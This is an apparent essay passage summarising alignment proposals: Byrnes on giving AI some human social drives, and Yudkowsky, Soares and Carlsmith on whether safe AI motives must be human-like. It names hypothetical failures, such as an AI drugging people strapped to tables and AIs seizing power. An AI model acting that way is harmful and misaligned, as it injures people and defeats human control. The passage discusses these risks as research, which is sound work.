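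Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, would give an AI only some human social drives. He would include the one that makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy. An AI with only that drive might strap everyone to tables and drug them, so he would add the desire to be well regarded by others. He thinks this desire leads to pride in being honest and helpful. He would leave out spite and the urge to pick fights.

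These drives require an AI to recognize what people feel, but perhaps not to feel it. Byrnes considers either giving the AI human-like emotions or letting it learn about ours by watching people, while programmers find and label the relevant concepts inside it. He leans toward the second, though he is unsure whether one of his proposed routes to honesty would require feelings. He also says it would be surprising if imitating biology turned out to be the best plan. So even Byrnes treats human-like drives as a good starting point without claiming they are the only one.

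Language models get much of their good behavior from imitating human text, and Byrnes doubts that the same method would work for a brain-like AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in a 2025 book that current methods will give powerful AIs strange, inhuman drives, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that the drives may be strange but thinks an AI can be safe without wanting what we want for the distant future. In his view, it has to follow instructions and refuse to seize power, but its reasons for refusing needn't be human. He compares it to an image classifier that makes mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough to use. He grants that strange motives would make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and that relying on them in machines smarter than us would be extremely dangerous.
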